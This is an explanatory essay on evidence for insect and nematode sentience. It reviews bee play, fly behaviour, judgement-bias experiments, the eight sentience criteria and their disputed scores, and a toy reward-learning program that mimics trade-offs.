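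Bees rolled balls most between three and seven days after emerging as adults. To test whether this was because the balls were new to them, the team gave balls to 46 workers of different ages that had never encountered one. Those no more than three days old at the start rolled balls 11 times on average, compared with 4 times for those over ten days old. Males and females rolled balls a similar number of times at their peak, but males' rolls lasted longer, at 4.8 seconds on average compared with 1.7 for females.

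Galpayage Dona and colleagues treat the age effect as another similarity to play, since many young mammals also play more than adults. But older workers spend more time gathering food, so they may just have been busier. The team explains the difference between the sexes in a similar way. Male bumblebees don't collect food for the colony, and the males in the experiment had no young queens to court, so they had little else to do.

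### Flies on a carousel

Some fruit flies keep going back to a spinning disc, which Triphan, Ferreira and Huetteroth (2025) call play-like behaviour in *Play-like behavior exhibited by the vinegar fly Drosophila melanogaster*. According to Northumbria University's *Flies can choose to play, reveals new study* (2025), the team put each of 95 flies alone under a small glass dome with food, water, open space and a disc that spun continuously. Another 95 flies had a disc that stayed still. The team filmed them for 3 to 14 days. The dome was too low for a fly to take off and land on the disc, so it had to walk or jump on.

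Some flies avoided the spinning disc, while others visited it repeatedly and stayed for long periods. The science journalist Wilcox, who reported on an earlier version of the study, writes that some flies spent at least 5% of their time on it, or more than an hour a day. Most flies fell between the avoiders and the seekers. The avoiders often got there by accident, for example through an uncoordinated jump, whereas the seekers usually walked onto the disc.

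In any group of 95 flies, some will spend more time on a disc than others, even if they have no interest in its movement. A test with two discs gives more convincing evidence of such an interest. The discs took turns spinning, switching every five minutes, and some flies went back and forth to whichever one was moving, which a preference for one spot in the dome can't explain.

Triphan and colleagues suggest that the flies are stimulating proprioception, the body's sense of its own position and movement. When a fly walks, its brain can predict many of the sensations its steps will produce. A spinning disc adds sensations that come from outside. Seeking these out might train the fly's brain to tell the two apart and so improve its control of its body. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis because nobody had a convincing account of why any animal seeks out passive movement. Leipzig University's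 *voluntary passive movement and its ethological relevance* describes a plan to test whether males that have used the carousel compete better for mates. A positive result would help explain how the spinning benefits the flies, but it would not show whether they enjoy it.

### Flies that prefer a ball that stays still

A second fly study looks more like the bee experiment but is weaker evidence of play. Iwasaki explains in *Fruit Flies Can Be Guided to Interact With a Ball* that flies don't seek out objects that have no attractive smell or taste. Iwasaki, Kawano and colleagues therefore steered each fly to a small plastic ball again and again in *Drosophila learn to prefer immobile spherical objects through repeated physical interaction* (2025). They projected a striped pinwheel around the fly and rotated the pattern left or right, which makes a fly turn the same way.

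The ball was almost as wide as the fly was long and weighed ten times as much as the fly. Pattison reports in *Fly ball!* that the team recorded nearly 30,000 interactions by 48 male flies. At first the flies showed little interest, but later they pulled at the balls, threw them with their whole bodies, jumped on and off, and rolled them by walking along the side. When the team offered both a loose ball and a fixed one that looked nearly the same, the flies came to prefer the fixed one.

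This preference weakened when the researchers silenced hΔ (h-delta) neurons. These cells lie in the fan-shaped body, and earlier work had linked them to navigation. Yang and Aso, who reviewed the study before publication, recommended repeating the silencing with other genetic lines, because the method might have affected other cells while the flies were developing.

Pattison calls the behaviour "play-like", but it fits Burghardt's criteria badly. The flies did not go to the ball of their own accord. The setting was also stressful, since Yang and Aso point out that the flies had no food or water and kept walking for about 18 hours until they died. Changes in their behaviour over that time could partly reflect hunger and exhaustion. Another review, on the website PREreview, notes that the pinwheel switched off only at the ball or within 5 millimetres of it. If flies dislike the pinwheel, they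 had a reason to stay there other than the ball itself.

The flies' preference is also the reverse of the bees'. A fly that enjoyed moving a ball should choose the loose one. Yang and Aso suggest that loose balls may have made the flies jump, and that jumping may work as a punishment in the fly brain, so that the flies learned to avoid the place where they had jumped.

Learning about objects is a simpler explanation. Huetteroth led the carousel study and had reason to welcome a second example of play in flies, but the title of Huetteroth (2025), a commentary on the ball study, is *Object learning*, which emphasizes learning rather than play. *Object manipulation and affordance learning in Drosophila* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that flies learned to push small balls without any explicit reward. Flies that first encountered an immovable ball took longer to start pushing, and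 flies that had already moved one ball were quicker to push another in a new setting. They seem to learn what they can do with a ball, which is useful to an animal that has to clear debris from its path.

### From "rewarding" to "enjoyed"

In these experiments, an activity counts as rewarding if an animal returns to it or to a place associated with it. Saying that the animal enjoys the activity adds the claim that it feels good. Galpayage Dona and colleagues add this claim when they suggest that rolling balls has "actual hedonic value" for bees. They may be right, but their experiments measured only where the bees went and what they did there.

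Inferring pleasure from ball rolling requires assuming that bees would not keep doing it unless it felt good. But an unconscious reward signal, one of the mechanisms Brown and Birch list, could just as easily keep them rolling. Some researchers define play as pleasant. By that definition, meeting the five criteria does not establish that an animal is playing, because none of them measures pleasure. "Play-like" is therefore the safer term for the behavior of both the bees and the carousel flies.

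The bees may have been exploring rather than playing, since bees investigate unfamiliar things that might contain food. Galpayage Dona and colleagues reply that exploration usually drops off quickly, whereas rolling increased over several days before it declined. This counts against a brief check for food, but not against a more general drive to handle moving objects. A learning program that is rewarded for novelty will also explore without any other reward.

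Rolling balls might also help bumblebees practice some of the abilities they use to get nectar out of flowers, a skill they have to learn. The mushroom bodies, which bees use for learning and memory, change most in the first week of adult life, at about the age when the bees rolled most. But nobody had yet tested whether bees that roll balls become better at handling flowers.

Ball-rolling could be both practice and enjoyable for a bee. If it prepares the bee for visiting flowers, that would explain why evolution favoured it, but not what prompts the bee to do it at a given moment. The prompt could be a pleasant feeling or an unfelt signal. The same is true if carousel flies are training their sense of motion. A useful function makes enjoyment less necessary as an explanation, but human children also practise skills through play and plainly enjoy it.

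### Bees that treat unclear signs as good ones

If a good experience puts an animal in a good mood, it should also affect how the animal responds to something unrelated. People in a bad mood tend to expect the worst from an unclear situation. Researchers test for the same tendency in animals with judgement bias tasks. They teach an animal that one signal means a reward and another means none, then show it a signal in between. Mendl (2026) counts more than 200 such studies in *Shared feelings?*. The only invertebrates tested are honeybees, bumblebees and fruit flies, according to *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* (2026).

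*Do Insects Have Emotions?* (Baracchi, Lihoreau and Giurfa, 2017) describes the first test of positive bias in bumblebees, which Perry, Baciadonna and Chittka published in 2016. The bees learned that flowers of one colour, blue or green, held sugar solution and that flowers of the other colour held water. Some bees then received an unexpected drop of 60% sugar solution on their way into the arena. These bees landed on flowers of intermediate colours sooner than the others did. They also resumed foraging sooner after a simulated attack, in which a sponge-tipped device gripped them for three seconds (*I'll Bee There for You*, Scientific American). A drug that blocks dopamine removed the sugar's effect on the bees' decisions.

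Baracchi and colleagues think the sugar may simply have made the bees keener to feed. Perry's team had argued against this partly because the bees did not fly faster, but the arena was only 61 centimetres long, too short to reveal much about the speed of an animal that flies at 4 to 5 metres per second. The bees that had received sugar also had warmer bodies, a sign of greater motivation to forage. The dopamine result was surprising too, because other evidence suggests that a different messenger, octopamine, signals sugar rewards in bees. The drug that Perry's team used to rule out octopamine acts mainly on serotonin.

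The extra sugar affected responses only to the in-between colours, but a general increase in appetite, applying equally to every colour, could still explain this. To use invented numbers, suppose the rewarded colour has an appeal of 10, the middle colour 5 and the unrewarded colour 0, and a bee lands promptly when appeal plus appetite is greater than 6. With an appetite of 0, it lands promptly only on the rewarded colour. If a drop of sugar raises its appetite to 2, the middle colour's total becomes 7 and the bee lands promptly there too. Its responses to the other colours stay the same, because it already landed promptly on the rewarded colour and the unrewarded colour's total is only 2.

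Chittka and colleagues reply that motivation is itself a mental state, so this objection replaces one emotion-related explanation with another. But hunger also changes what a worm will do for food, and the worm doesn't have to feel hungry for this to happen.

Strang and Muth (2023), in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, offer an explanation based on how animals learn. They trained bees to visit one colour and avoid another, then tested them on six colours, some of which lay beyond the rewarded colour, on the side away from the avoided one. Bees given extra sugar visited an in-between colour more often, as in the earlier work, but tended to visit a colour beyond the rewarded one less often. A bee that was generally more hopeful or more eager should have been readier to try both.

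Animals trained in this way often favour colours slightly further from the unrewarded one, an effect called peak shift. The sugar seemed to weaken peak shift, and it made no difference in follow-up experiments without peak shift. This is a serious alternative explanation, but the evidence for it has limits. Each of the three experiments used 32 bees, and the researchers analysed only each bee's first 20 visits, so more visits to one colour meant fewer to the others. In one follow-up, the bees learned only about a rewarded colour, so the in-between colour could not be confused with an unrewarded one and was no longer ambiguous in the same way.

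A better design has the bee choose between two places. Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024), in *Physically stressed bees expect less reward in an active choice judgement bias test*, taught bumblebees that one colour meant a high reward in one chamber and another colour meant a low reward in a different chamber. When shown an intermediate colour, physically stressed bees were less likely than others to enter the high-reward chamber. A loss of energy might make a bee slower, but it gives the bee no reason to prefer the low-reward chamber. Read and Nityananda also found no support for trade-offs in the heated-feeder data, so they do not readily accept claims about bee emotions. Their result is about a negative state, but it makes it more plausible that both good and bad experiences change what bees expect.

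### Optimism that spreads between bees

Romero-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) report in *Positive affective contagion in bumblebees* that one bee can pass this bias to another. According to Mendl, the researchers trained bees on blue and green flowers, then let each spend 30 seconds with another bee before testing it on intermediate colours. Each group had 24 bees.

| What happened before the test | Quicker to visit the middle colour? |
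|---|---|
| The bee drank sugar itself | Yes |
| It met a bee that had just drunk sugar | Yes |
| It met a bee that had not | No |
| It met a bee that had drunk sugar, in the dark | No |
| It saw such a bee through a long transparent partition | Yes |
| It saw such a bee through a short transparent partition | No |

The effect did not spread in the dark, which suggests that smell and touch alone do not pass it on. The result with the long partition suggests that sight is enough, but the result with the short partition is harder to explain. The researchers think the long partition forced the bees to stay closer together, and Mendl points out that they could check this by measuring how much time the bees spent near each other.

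A second test used a T-shaped maze in which bees had learned to expect richer sugar on one side and poorer sugar on the other. When the colour was ambiguous, bees in the reward group chose the richer side more often. Mendl describes these bees as having drunk sugar themselves, but the team's data files label the groups "social reward" and "social control". If the labels are right, excitement alone is also a poor explanation for the spread, because it would not favour one side of the maze.

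The bias could still spread without any feeling. A bee that has just fed may move differently, and the sight of it may lead other bees to expect food. Mendl regards the study as the first evidence of contagion in an invertebrate, but separates four components of emotion: behaviour, activity in the body and nervous system, effects on thinking, and conscious experience. Researchers can measure the first three in animals but have to infer the fourth. Some evidence suggests that even people can have unconscious emotions.

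### Why pleasure matters in a debate about pain

None of the eight criteria mention play or optimism, and most of them concern harm. So an insect could enjoy rolling balls, and therefore be sentient, without meeting any of them.

Nociception is the usual alternative explanation for an insect's response to heat or injury, but it can't explain why a bee leaves a clear path to roll a ball. Evidence from play therefore avoids one of the main objections to evidence from pain. But the two kinds of evidence are only partly independent, because if bees learn from rewards and penalties without feeling either, both their play and their avoidance of hot feeders could be unfelt.

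If insects can feel pleasure, that would also change what people owe them. Evidence of a chronic-pain-like state in flies is a reason to avoid injuring them, but an animal that can enjoy things may also be worse off in an empty box, even if nothing there hurts it. Giving captive bumblebees a few wooden balls would be a cheap precaution. Galpayage Dona and colleagues note that no law protects bumblebees in research and no official guidelines cover their care.

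## Where different authors draw the lower bound

The eight criteria do not include play, but they have shaped most recent comparisons between small animals. Some of the results are odd, such as a nematode meeting more of the criteria than a bee on published counts.

### Scores for insects

Gibbons and colleagues drew on more than 350 studies to score six orders of insects. Orders are the large groups into which biologists sort species, such as beetles or flies. The team counted a criterion as met only if its confidence was high or very high. "High" meant that the evidence had convinced the team, although there was still room for reasonable doubt. Adults scored as follows:

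| Adult insects | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Flies and mosquitoes | 6 |
| Cockroaches and termites | 6 |
| Bees, wasps and ants | 4 |
| Crickets and grasshoppers | 3 |
| Butterflies and moths | 3 |
| Beetles | Fewer than 3 |

According to *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2025), flies and cockroaches both met the first four criteria, which concern the nervous system and its chemistry, and the seventh, on learning. Flies also met the criterion on trade-offs, and cockroaches met the one on protecting injuries, bringing each to six.

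Later experiments could change some of these scores. If assessors accept that bees and crickets groom a heated antenna flexibly, bees could rise to five and crickets to four. But Read and Nityananda's criticism of the heated-feeder experiment weakens the evidence that bees make trade-offs, so a strict assessor might take a point away from bees.

A failed test and no test also receive the same score. Fischer and colleagues know of only one study that counts as negative evidence for any insect on any criterion, an experiment in which injured honeybees did not choose morphine. Bees score zero on that criterion, and so does every insect that nobody has tested on it.

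### How a worm can outscore a bee

Researchers looking at much the same evidence disagree about how many criteria for sentience *C. elegans* meets. Zalucki and colleagues credit it with five, Andrews is confident of four, and Irvine (2022), in *Independence, weight and priority of evidence for sentience*, gives it three. Birch is sceptical of all but one.

| Criterion | Zalucki and colleagues | Andrews | Irvine | Birch |
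|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Brain regions that combine the senses | Yes | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| 4. Chemicals change the response to harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| 5. Motivational trade-offs | Yes | Not counted | Not counted | Doubtful |
| 7. Learning about harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Zalucki and colleagues give their total in a single sentence, with no confidence level for any criterion. They needed a premise to argue from and were not claiming that worms are conscious. Gibbons and colleagues counted a criterion only when they had high confidence that it was met, so the worm's total of five and the bee's total of four are not directly comparable.

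The assessors also read the criteria differently. Irvine says the worm does not integrate its senses, while Zalucki's team says its interneurons bring the senses together. Birch writes that the worm's tiny brain combines information from several senses, which is almost the wording of the second criterion. He still doubts that the worm meets it, because he thinks the theories behind the list support a narrower reading. On those theories, the brain has to represent its options and evaluate them. That view is reasonable, but a reader could not infer it from the list alone.

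Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?*, state that the more criteria an animal meets, the more likely it is to feel pain. This rule works when new evidence comes in about one animal and everything else stays the same. It doesn't follow that an animal that meets five criteria is more likely to feel pain than one that meets four. Fischer and colleagues point out that unconscious people have nociceptors, brain regions that combine information and connections between the two, and that they respond to painkillers. Unconscious people therefore meet four criteria, the same number as bees.

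Some criteria also overlap. Irvine observes that an animal that meets the third criterion, having nerves that link its nociceptors to integrating brain regions, must also meet the first two, so one discovery can satisfy all three. She thinks trade-offs provide most of the evidence, because if an animal convincingly weighs harm against reward, signals of harm must be reaching some central system. In her view, the two criteria that involve painkillers add little because they mostly repeat what the others test.

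Fischer and colleagues suggest giving more important criteria more points, and awarding all of a criterion's points for robust evidence but perhaps a quarter for weak evidence. Suppose, with invented weights, that trade-offs are worth 3 points and every other criterion 1. A fly with robust evidence for its six criteria scores 8. The worm scores 7 if the evidence for all of Zalucki's five criteria is robust, but only 1 + 0.25 × 6 = 2.5 if it is robust for nociceptors and weak for the other four. With equal weights, the fly scores 6 and the worm 5 or 2. In this example, the quality of the evidence matters far more than the weights.

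The number of criteria met also depends on how researchers group the insects. Fischer and colleagues say that adult insects would meet seven criteria if researchers pooled the evidence for all of them, although no single order meets more than six. Even an order can be too broad. Most of the evidence for the order that includes bees comes from fairly large social bees and wasps, but most of its species are tiny, solitary parasitic wasps. An order can also score badly on nociceptors just because nobody has looked for them. Fleas and scorpionflies, for example, are the closest relatives of flies, and no insect that researchers have studied completely lacks the genes for the channels that nociceptors use.

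### Birch's line between adults and larvae

Birch classes all adult insects as sentience candidates, and insect larvae, nematodes, spiders and snails as investigation priorities. He bases his case for insects on markers of pain, judgement bias, brain structure, and tests of memory and learning.

The memory tests measure whether an animal can hold something in mind. In a maze with several arms, honeybees looking for food avoid the arms they have already visited. In a Y-shaped maze, they can learn to pick the branch that matches the colour or smell at the entrance, or to pick the one that doesn't. In 2022, Dhruv Grover and colleagues trained fruit flies to link a visual signal with an event that came after a gap. A distraction during the gap disrupted this learning, which suggests that it depended on attention. In people, this kind of learning seems to need awareness of the signal. But the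 flies, unlike people learning to blink just before a puff of air, did not have to time their response. There is also some evidence that people can hold things in working memory that they never consciously saw.

Birch thinks this evidence, taken together, is enough to make bees and fruit flies sentience candidates. Nobody has tested most other insects for these abilities, so he bases his argument for them on brain anatomy. All adult insects have a central complex, the brain structure that helps them navigate and control their movements, and it has changed little over 500 million years. Birch accepts all fishes as candidates because they share midbrain structures with the few species researchers have studied closely. He thinks refusing insects the same treatment would be a double standard.

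This step increases the number of candidate species at least twentyfold, since there are about 45,000 species of vertebrates and at least a million known species of insects. Birch admits that someone could meet the same demand for consistency by instead moving sharks, lampreys and most adult insects down to investigation priorities.

He leaves out larvae because their central complex is not fully developed. It is already visible in a fruit fly larva at its last stage before metamorphosis, but it becomes much more elaborate afterwards. Larvae also go through several stages, six in the black soldier fly and nine to 24 in the mealworm, so a conclusion about the last stage may not apply to the first. This matters because many insect farms kill larvae before they become adults.

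Birch classes adult beetles as sentience candidates and caterpillars only as investigation priorities, although Gibbons and colleagues found that last-stage caterpillars meet three or four criteria and adult beetles fewer than three. His line depends largely on the central complex, so anyone who doubts that this brain region has anything to do with feeling has little reason to draw the line where he does.

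He is less confident about excluding nematodes than his count of one might suggest. He says no animal would be an absurd candidate for sentience, and he would accept the worm as a candidate if it really met many of the criteria. His doubt is about how the worm makes its choices. He thinks crabs and bees represent what they stand to gain or lose, whereas in the worm, hunger acts almost directly on threat detection. He describes this as a single inhibitory connection between two neurons. Ghosh and colleagues found a more complex mechanism, but it is still very direct, so his main point holds.

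### Barron and Klein's model of the body in space

The biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein published the argument from the central complex in 2016. They draw on the neuroscientist Björn Merker's theory that the vertebrate midbrain and some connected structures combine sensory information with copies of the commands sent to the muscles and information about the body's needs. The resulting model represents the moving animal in its surroundings and ranks the animal's needs so that it can decide what to do next. Merker thinks this is enough for experience, even without a cortex.

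Barron and Klein say that the central complex models the insect's body in space, as the midbrain does in vertebrates. To conclude that insects have experiences, they also have to assume that the midbrain produces experience because of the general kind of computation it performs. If the exact algorithm matters, or the kind of tissue that runs it, an insect could model its body well and still feel nothing. Birch thinks this assumption is a realistic possibility, but that many researchers will doubt it.

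Barron and Klein place nematodes below the bound. In their view, worms search for food more or less at random and respond to whatever is immediately around them, whereas an insect can head straight for a place where it found food before. Zalucki and colleagues cite the T-maze experiment against this view. The experiment doesn't show that worms have a map, but it makes it harder to claim that they respond only to what they sense at the moment. Brown and Birch find no sign of representation in the worm's trade-offs, but they allow that it may be capable of a form of spatial learning.

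The argument has a gap whatever the maze results are. In Merker's theory, a model of this kind is enough for experience. To exclude worms, Barron and Klein also need the claim that experience requires such a model, though an animal might feel hungry without any sense of where it is. Zalucki and colleagues read them as making both claims, but the evidence from the vertebrate midbrain supports only the first.

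### Ginsburg and Jablonka's learning line

Ginsburg and Jablonka wrote in 2007 that an animal is conscious, in a very basic way, if it has integrated overall sensations that guide its actions and let it learn flexibly by association. Zalucki and colleagues think the nematode meets this criterion because it combines several senses and learns from experience.

In their later work, Ginsburg and Jablonka use a stricter criterion, tying consciousness to "unlimited associative learning", which includes learning about new and complex stimuli and linking events separated in time. Bees and flies show parts of this. A worm that learns to avoid an odour paired with acid would need to do considerably more to meet the criterion.

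The stricter version is easier to defend because even very small pieces of nervous system can do simple learning. Birch describes experiments in which a cluster of nerve cells removed from a sea slug could still learn from reward, and so could a single neuron taken from the cluster. If one cell can learn this way, such learning is poor evidence of sentience. But a theory of consciousness determines which abilities the stricter version adds, so people who don't accept the theory may not find that version any more convincing.

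### Starting from the assumption that all animals are conscious

These authors all look for evidence that would qualify an animal as sentient. Andrews proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that scientists would assume every animal is conscious until there is sufficient evidence that it is not. This assumption would cover nematodes and even sponges, which have no neurons.

Andrews uses sponges to challenge the marker method. Their larvae swim away from light, and the surfaces around them affect how long they take to settle. If a larva turned out to trade off avoiding light against reaching a good surface, we could take this as evidence that sponges are sentient or as a reason to stop using trade-offs as a marker. Under the rules of the eight criteria, we should do neither and say that we don't know. Andrews also objects that markers can only count as evidence for sentience. Fischer and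 colleagues accept part of this criticism and want assessors to treat good evidence that a marker is absent as evidence against sentience.

Sebo (2026), in *Everything and nothing is conscious*, discusses Andrews's proposal alongside other alternatives to the traditional assumption that animals lack consciousness until evidence shows otherwise. Irina Mikhalevich would start from whichever hypothesis has the best evidence, while Mike Dacey would have no default. Elliott Sober also wants to avoid defaults, because seeing consciousness where there is none is as much a mistake as missing it. Even someone who wants an inclusive default has to choose which category it covers. If scientists assumed that everything with a nervous system is conscious, they would include worms but exclude sponges. If they required highly complex cognition, they might exclude insects too.

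Sebo thinks that different assumptions can suit different purposes. A laboratory might assume that worms are conscious because this leads to better experiments, even if its members think the evidence points the other way. He sees a risk that people will mistake the working assumption for a finding. The risk seems serious here, because someone who hears that scientists "assume all animals are conscious" may well think they have found that sponges are conscious. Andrews's default also treats sponges and bees alike, so it doesn't help anyone decide which to protect first.

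### Authors who leave insects out

On the opposite view, the lower bound is somewhere above insects. Adamo's earlier review, *Do insects feel pain?* (2016), reports no known neural or behavioural signs of the emotional side of pain in insects. In 2019, Adamo still judged insect pain unlikely. Since then, researchers have reported some possible signs, including the pessimism that Procenko and colleagues found in physically stressed bumblebees. Key, Zalucki and Brown also exclude flies, because of how a fly's brain is wired.

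Older sceptics were often less certain than their reputation suggests. The entomologist V. B. Wigglesworth wrote in 1980 that insects mostly behave as though damage to their outer covering does not hurt, but he was sure that the right stimulus, such as high temperature, could cause them pain. He recommended that researchers disable an insect's nervous system before cutting it. C. H. Eisemann and colleagues, whose 1984 paper became a standard source for the view that insects feel nothing, repeated his advice.

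The philosopher Peter Carruthers excludes insects for a different reason. In 2007 he accepted that invertebrates have beliefs and desires, but denied that they have any moral claim on us, and called the belief that they do "a serious moral perversion". Experiments on bees could not refute this moral position. Birch replies that our duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering is a firmer starting point than the intuition that insects don't matter.

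### Putting a number on it

A few people have tried to estimate how likely it is that an insect is conscious. The best-known estimate is Luke Muehlhauser's, from his work for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. In *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, Muehlhauser (2017) concluded that mammals, birds and fishes are more likely than not to be conscious and that insects are unlikely to be. In a public question session, *Hi, I'm Luke Muehlhauser. AMA about Open Philanthropy's new report on consciousness*, he put the probability for the fruit fly at 10%, and said he would perhaps have put it below 5% before the project. Later discussions of the report also cite a figure of 25%.

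Muehlhauser based these figures on his own judgement, not a formula. He found no theory of consciousness satisfying, so he considered how closely animals resemble humans, which abilities might be necessary or sufficient for consciousness, and general reasons to think consciousness is common or rare. He says that he is not a specialist and that the probabilities are "very 'made-up' and difficult to justify".

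The 10% is also hard to interpret. It is his estimate for consciousness, which need not feel good or bad, so if sentience requires experiences that do, the chance that a fly is sentient should be no higher. He thinks the boundary of consciousness is fuzzy, like the boundary of life, and depends partly on what we choose to count, so some of the uncertainty in his number comes from the meaning of "consciousness" rather than from gaps in what we know about flies.

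One part of an invertebrate survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, covers ten features of anatomy and evolution and five kinds of reaction to harm, and explains how much each should count. The organisation treats the number of neurons as modest evidence at best. It thinks nociceptors may be necessary for pain but are far from sufficient, that some form of central processing is probably necessary for consciousness, and that protecting an injury over a long period is more informative than pulling away. It counts a short life slightly against sentience, because pleasure and pain are most useful to an animal that has time to learn from them. A worm lives for two or three weeks, but octopuses also have short lives, rarely more than a year or two, and nobody knows how short a life must be to count against sentience.

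A list like this makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but to get a probability from it, we also need a starting probability. Suppose the evidence about flies is ten times as likely if flies are sentient as if they aren't. Two people who accept this evidence and give it the same weight can still reach very different conclusions. Someone who began at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, would end up at odds of 10 to 99, which is about 9%. Someone who began at 50% would end up at about 91%.

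When markers overlap, an assessor can count the same evidence more than once. Suppose each of the first three criteria seems to double the odds of sentience. The third includes the other two, so meeting all three might only double the odds, whereas a careless assessor would treat them as independent and multiply the odds by eight.

For these reasons, Muehlhauser's 10% is most useful as a record of what one careful person thought after reading widely. He took insects seriously and thought them much less likely to be conscious than fishes, but we can infer very little from the difference between 10% and 20%. Putting a number on the worm is even harder, since assessors disagree about whether it meets one criterion or five. Rough judgements can still affect what people do. Muehlhauser's early findings helped persuade the funder to look into fish welfare, and grants of more than a million dollars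 followed.

### The New York Declaration and after

The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, published by a group of scientists and philosophers in April 2024, says there is at least a realistic possibility of conscious experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects as well as octopuses, crabs and their relatives. It does not name nematodes, but it presents its list of invertebrates as a minimum. Sebo, who helped organise the declaration, thinks it shows wide agreement that many animals have a realistic chance of being conscious and that people should consider their welfare.

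Andrews and Birch were also among the organisers. Andrews would presume that a worm is conscious, while Birch wants more research before he treats it as a candidate, but the declaration's wording is open enough that both could sign. Because only people who agree with a declaration sign it, the signatures are better evidence that the idea of insect consciousness has become respectable than of what most researchers believe.

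Later statements have mostly addressed what should follow from a realistic possibility of sentience. Fischer and colleagues defend recommending legal protection for animals that meet five of the eight criteria. They compare insects with birds, which the United States brought under its Animal Welfare Act in 1970, except for those in research and farming. By their count, the evidence available then would have shown that birds met only three criteria. If that decision was right, they argue, much better evidence should be enough to justify precautions for insects.

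One objection is that birds are vertebrates and were always more likely to be sentient. Fischer and colleagues answer that many people in 1970 thought of birds as little more than automata. This answer is partly convincing, but their argument may also cover more animals than they intend. Irvine judges that *C. elegans* meets three criteria, as many as birds met in 1970. Anyone who wants to protect insects but not worms on these grounds has to explain why the worm's three count for less, which raises again the questions about quality and weight that a simple count avoids.

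Some authors also question the search for a single line. Veit (2022), in *Confidence Levels or Degrees of Sentience?*, argues that sentience has many dimensions and that researchers need many methods to study them. For example, a bee might have moods but little pain, and a crab the reverse, yet both could get the same total out of eight.

### What the authors disagree about

Some of the disagreement is about facts that researchers can test. Barron and Klein's lower bound would move if worms turned out to navigate with an internal map. Birch says he would reconsider nematodes if they proved to have internal representations of threats and rewards. Adamo's case would be weaker if the parts of the insect brain that process harm were well connected.

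It is harder to settle how much weight a marker should carry. Birch and Zalucki's team largely agree about what happens inside a hungry worm, and both think its apparent trade-offs are no evidence of feeling. But Zalucki's team concludes that trade-offs are a poor marker because the worm makes them, while Birch says the worm's behaviour isn't the kind of trade-off that counts. This difference matters little for the worm but a great deal for bees. On Birch's view, their choices at the heated feeders are already some evidence of sentience, while on Zalucki's view those choices need a separate argument to count as evidence.

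The remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof, and it may matter less in practice than one would expect from the arguments. Fischer and colleagues report that Adamo takes precautions with the insects in her laboratory, although she thinks they are unlikely to feel pain.

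## A reward-learning program that avoids harm

A reinforcement learning agent can make the same choice as a bee at a heated feeder using two stored numbers. The strength of the bee's choice as evidence of sentience depends partly on how simple a system can be and still make that choice.

### Two feeders and two stored values

Imagine a program that chooses, over and over, between a cool feeder and a hot one. For each feeder it stores a value, Q, which is its running estimate of the reward there. Both values start at 0. After each visit, the program updates the value of the feeder it has just used:

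Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward from that visit. The prediction error, r − Q, is the reward the program received minus the reward it expected. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the fraction of this error added to Q on each visit.

The cool feeder always gives a reward of 1. The hot feeder gives s − 2, where s is its sugar and 2 is the penalty for the heat. If s is 5, the reward is 3. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of the hot feeder rises from 0 to 1.5 after one visit, 2.25 after two and about 2.6 after three, and eventually settles at 3.

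The program chooses partly at random, but favours the feeder with the higher value:

chance of choosing the hot feeder = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(Q_hot − Q_cool)))

Once the values have settled, the choices look like this:

| Sugar in the hot feeder (s) | Q_hot | Q_cool | Chance of choosing the hot feeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | About 2% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | About 98% |

Changing the heat has a similar effect. With s at 5, raising the heat penalty from 2 to 4 lowers the chance of choosing the hot option from 98% to 50%, and raising it to 6 lowers the chance to 2%. This meets the definition of a motivational trade-off. The program also chooses from memory, before it receives any signal of heat or sugar. In the bee experiment, researchers varied the sugar in the cool feeders instead, but only the difference between the two values matters to the program.

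The program's heat penalty always divides the odds of choosing the hot feeder by about 55, however good the alternative is. The program therefore doesn't reproduce the disputed finding that heat puts bees off more when there is good food elsewhere. A programmer could reproduce it by making the penalty grow with the value of the other feeder.

### An injury variable and a novelty bonus

A second rule can imitate sensitisation. Suppose the program leaves any surface hotter than a threshold, and that

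threshold = 42 °C − 4 °C × injury

where injury is 0 for an intact program and 1 for an injured one. An injured program now leaves at 38 °C, as the injured flies tried to do, and goes on doing so for as long as the variable stays at 1.

The program leaves out the dying nerve cells that made the flies oversensitive, and anything that might happen between tests. On a cool surface the injury variable has no effect, because the program uses it only to decide whether to leave. Nobody knows whether an injured fly on a cool surface is in a lasting bad state, but we can read the program's code and see that it has no such state.

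Play-like behaviour needs a bonus for novelty. Suppose the program receives 2/n the nth time it rolls a ball, and 0.5 for walking straight past to the food. The first roll is worth 2, the second 1 and the fourth 0.5, so at first the program will leave a clear path to roll a ball that never provides food. After the fourth roll, rolling the ball is worth less than walking to the food, so the program stops doing it.

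The bees' rolling increased for several days before it declined, whereas this bonus only falls. A bonus for getting better at predicting how the ball moves might rise and then fall. One of the standard criteria for play is that it happens only when the animal is free from stress, and it's harder to say what that would mean for the program. A programmer could add an energy level and switch off the bonus whenever energy runs low. The behaviour would then fit the criterion, but tracking an energy level would not give the program stress or comfort.

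### The program against the eight criteria

The basic program, which has only two values, does poorly on the eight criteria if we read them strictly, but surprisingly well if we read them loosely.

| Criterion | The basic program | What a programmer could add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | It receives a heat signal, but has no nerve cells and nothing that heat could damage. | A simulated body that heat damages |
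| 2. Brain regions that combine the senses | It combines sugar and heat in one number. | A shared store for more senses |
| 3. Connections between the two | The heat signal feeds directly into that number. | Nothing |
| 4. Drugs change the response to harm | No | A "drug" variable that reduces the heat cost |
| 5. Motivational trade-offs | Yes | Nothing |
| 6. Flexible protection of an injured part | No, because it has no body. | A list of body parts and a rule for tending the damaged one |
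| 7. Learning about harm beyond the simplest association | Arguable. It learns from the results of its own choices, but can't link events across a gap. | A fading record of recent events, so that a late reward can still affect their values |
| 8. Valuing painkillers when injured | No | A feeder containing a painkiller |

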